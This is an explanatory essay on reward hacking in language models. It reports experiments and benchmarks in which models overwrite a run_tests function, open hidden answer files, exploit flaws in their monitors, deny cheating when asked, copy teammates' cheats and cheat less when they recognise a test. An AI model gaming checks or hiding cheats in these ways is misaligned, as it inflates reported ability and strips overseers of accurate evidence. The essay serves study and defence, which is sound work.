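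Honest work is also a general strategy, and variety helps it just as much. Whether training favors honest work or reward-seeking then depends largely on the verifiers. If every verifier is sound, both strategies earn the same reward and training favors neither, but if some are unsound, reward-seeking earns more. A laboratory that adds thousands of environments without checking their verifiers may therefore make each exploit rarer while strengthening the model's habit of looking for exploits. That conclusion is an inference, which could be tested directly by training two models on equally varied tasks, one with sound verifiers and the other with unsound ones, and comparing their reward-seeking.

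### The case for changing the training

Verifiers will never be perfect. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any imperfect score is hackable, and even the best automated repairs left many Terminal-Bench tasks open to an attacker who could read the code. Some researchers therefore want to find out when a model learns an available exploit, so that developers can make that learning less likely.

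Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues that reward hacking is partly a problem of training dynamics. Its researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 100 steps on short writing tasks and secretly rewarded an unrelated word. If $v$ is the score on the visible task, $h$ is 1 when the word appears and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is the weight of the hidden reward, the total reward was

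$$R = (1-w)\,v + w\,h$$

They first varied how common the word was before training, using stories about an ancient forest.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half of stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still climbing. Rarity can protect a short run, so Prime Intellect goes slightly too far in concluding that no exploit is too rare to be dangerous. The model wrote 128 responses per step, so "Tuesday" would have turned up about once every five steps from the start. An exploit with a one-in-ten-million chance per response would almost certainly never have appeared in the run's 12,800 responses. Laboratories train for much longer, so rarity protects them less.

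Next, they varied the visible task while rewarding the word "silver".

| Visible score | How it behaved | Steps until half of responses had "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check | At its maximum from the start | 47 |
| Must pass any one check | At its maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

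The model learned the hidden word fastest when it had nothing else to learn. If every response in a group gets the same visible score, their rewards differ only by whether they contain "silver", so the update reinforces the word. Tasks that are too hard therefore encourage exploits, as in the worked example, and so do tasks the model has already mastered. This gives laboratories another reason to remove tasks with very high pass rates.

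Attempts to block the exploit sometimes made it more common. When the researchers banned the letter v, the model struggled to comply, its visible score stopped improving, and it still learned the hidden word, "silver". When they told it not to write about metals, its use of "silver" began rising sharply at step 41 instead of step 64. A 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, at step 53 instead of 66. The researchers suggest that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely, but one small model of each size is weak evidence for this.

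Moderate difficulty only delayed the exploit, since even the slowest of the five runs reached 50% by step 77. In this experiment, a model can add "silver" to an honest response, but in many real cases the exploit replaces the honest work, as a forged key does. In other experiments, on small grid-based games, larger models, better credit assignment and different prompts all failed to remove the hacking. Choosing tasks of the right difficulty takes little effort and probably helps, but removing the reward for "silver" would have solved the problem completely.

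### Penalties, screening and inoculation

Other researchers compared several ways to stop a model from learning one exploit. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems from LeetCode. The verifier called a function named run_tests, and the model's solution could replace that function with its own version. Before training, the model exploited this loophole in 0.09% of attempts. It discovered the loophole in every training run after about 80 to 100 steps, and by the end it cheated on 79% of the evaluation problems.

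The researchers then added a monitor to look for cheating during training. In some runs, a flagged attempt received a penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer. In others, it had no influence on the update, a method they call screening. They ran each version three times.

| Intervention | Average cheating rate after training |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Perfect monitor, penalty | about 0% |
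| Perfect monitor, screening | 0.9% |
| Monitor with 90% accuracy, penalty | 15% |
| Detector reading the model's activations, penalty | 0% |

The perfect monitor depends on a better verifier, although it looks like a repair to the model. It used the full set of real tests to find solutions that passed only their own version of run_tests. A developer with such a monitor could use it as the reward and wouldn't need the penalty.

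The activation detector is a stronger argument for working on the model. It was right only about 80% of the time during training, yet it did better than the monitor that was 90% accurate. The researchers think it may have detected early signs of cheating as well as completed cheats. But they trained it on labelled examples of this same loophole, so the result doesn't show whether it would catch an unknown one.

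A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did worse as a monitor, identifying cheating with 67% accuracy on prepared examples but only about 50% during training. The model being trained also learned to exploit flaws in some monitors. A monitor that affects the reward is in practice part of the verifier, so a model can learn to exploit its weaknesses too.

Screening removed the cheating attempts but kept correct solutions that unnecessarily replaced run_tests. Training continued to reinforce that replacement, and full cheating slowly became more common too.

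In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that exploiting the loophole is acceptable, or even asks for it, then removes this instruction before using the model. The idea is that cheating with permission counts as following instructions, so training reinforces obedience instead of a tendency to cheat.

In Anthropic's study, inoculation was one of three remedies that worked against the wider misbehaviour, along with preventing the cheating itself and using more varied safety training. In the LeetCode experiment, it gave only modest protection against cheating after training, its effect varied a lot between runs, and it made the model worse at programming. Both results could be right because the studies measured different things, and a model might still know how to cheat without becoming malicious in general. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that inoculation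 can still lead to unwanted generalisation.

Inoculation also does not make the score more accurate. If half of a model's passes come from cheating with permission, the reward still overstates the model's ability, and half of its successful attempts train the wrong skill.

### How often models cheat when nobody asks them to

According to MIRI, the independent evaluator METR reported in 2025 that reward hacking was becoming more evident. Longterm Wiki's *Reward Hacking* reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked its reward in 1–2% of attempts, and that the rate was 43 times higher when the model could see the scoring function. Differences between the tasks may explain part of that gap.

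ImpossibleBench, also from 2025, consists of benchmarks altered so that the tests contradict the instructions and no honest solution can pass. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* tested four newer models on it (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2), and each cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks. The same models cheated at most 2% of the time on another benchmark, EvilGenie.

Part of this difference may come from confusion about what the user wants. When the tests and the instructions disagree, a programmer might reasonably assume the tests are right. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* avoids contradictory instructions and offers natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from nearby files. Across 13 frontier models, the cheating rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. A comparison of two closely related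 DeepSeek models also linked reinforcement learning with much more cheating.

These studies depend on identifying which attempts were cheats, and both human and model judges make mistakes. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* by planting the flaws themselves. They wrap an existing environment in a program that forwards every action to it. For each planted flaw, they define a function $h(\text{observation}, \text{action})$ that equals 1 if the action exploits the flaw and 0 otherwise. To measure the cheating rate, they count the runs in which any $h$ equals 1.

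Roth and colleagues planted four kinds of flaw in text games and tested 12 models. In the word game Wordle, for example, the model also had access to a small file system where a hidden file contained the answer, and opening that file counted as a cheat. On average, the models exploited 17.2% of the opportunities, but a single model's rate could vary a lot between kinds of flaw. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution, yet it exploited bugs in the game's code 28% of the time.

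In a smaller set of games, most models cheated more as the games got harder. Telling them to follow the rules reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. When a model played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, one cheat almost always led to more.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applies the same method to the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each container gets an extra folder with the reference solution and the tests, as if someone had left them there by accident, and a program records any access to those files. Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of tasks. A general request to avoid unintended shortcuts reduced this to 15.9%, and a ban on opening solution or test files reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% after the general request, and it still opened the folder in 16.3% of tasks after an explicit instruction not to.

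A specific ban can also leave a loophole. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, but it ran the solution script and then reasoned that running it might be allowed.

The rates without a warning could overstate or understate cheating. A note in the folder explains that it contains reference solutions and tests, but doesn't forbid reading them. In one case, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user so and offered to redo the task without them. The program counts that as a hack, although it is much less dishonest than hiding the source. The program also misses every exploit that doesn't involve the planted files, so the true rate could be higher.

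Cheating can be common on tasks with real loopholes too. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking puzzles and audited all the attempts. When the models received no warning, 37.1% of their passes involved cheating. They mostly cheated by finding published solutions or reading the answer from the evaluation's files. Their average score was 41.5%, but it would have been 26.1% if only legitimate solutions had counted. CAISI had found cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench logs, but it tested older models and measured cheating as a share of attempts rather than passes. The strictest warning reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, though it increased cheating in four models.

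All five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cyber tasks, and most didn't admit it when asked, as Constantin reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026).

Models can also pick up cheating from each other without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. When told that anything passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was any work to see. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated. A verifier that catches a cheat therefore doesn't stop it from spreading if other agents can read the rejected attempt.

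### The newest models

In December 2026, several news outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. The tracker's reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

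| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). They show that low rates are possible, but a recent release doesn't guarantee one, since Gemini 4 Hydrogen came out in the same month as GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is wider than fooling a verifier. In one scenario, it counted an agent as cheating for deleting a large file that another team was still using, when the agent had to free up disk space.

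The low rates might also partly reflect models recognising tests. OpenAI writes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (November 2026) added one sentence to a task with a planted shortcut, saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

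That sentence could have worked as an ordinary warning, so it doesn't prove that Fable 5.2 behaves well only under observation. But peralice also found that Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most environments with planted shortcuts. When given a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task whose verifier had real flaws, it cheated by moving work outside the part of the program that the verifier measured. The author calls these results very tentative, and one task can't establish a rate. Still, they suggest that a model may avoid obvious traps and exploit ordinary mistakes. A planted flaw, such as a folder full of answers, makes cheating easy to count but also makes the test easy to recognise.

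Even if the low rates are accurate, they give little protection in training. Huang's team used 8,192 responses per training step. If 0.8% of those responses contained a successful cheat, each step would reinforce about 66 cheats. In Prime Intellect's experiment, a word that initially appeared in 0.16% of stories appeared in nearly half of them after 100 steps. A developer who starts a new training run with an honest model therefore still needs a sound verifier to keep it from learning to cheat.

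A public benchmark also has to score models that cheat often. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash can each solve half of a benchmark's tasks without cheating, and 15% of the tasks are exploitable, as in the lower count for Terminal-Bench 2.0. If each model cheats on the exploitable tasks it can't solve at the rate Gray Swan measured, GPT gains less than 0.1 points and Gemini gains 4.7. The benchmark would then rank Gemini higher even though both models have the same ability.

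Lower exploitation rates help most in a private test that a company runs once and never trains on. If the company has good evidence that its model rarely exploits ordinary flaws, it can use a simpler verifier and check a sample of the passes by hand. A low score on planted traps isn't enough evidence, because the company's own verifier may have the kind of flaw that Fable 5.2 still exploited.
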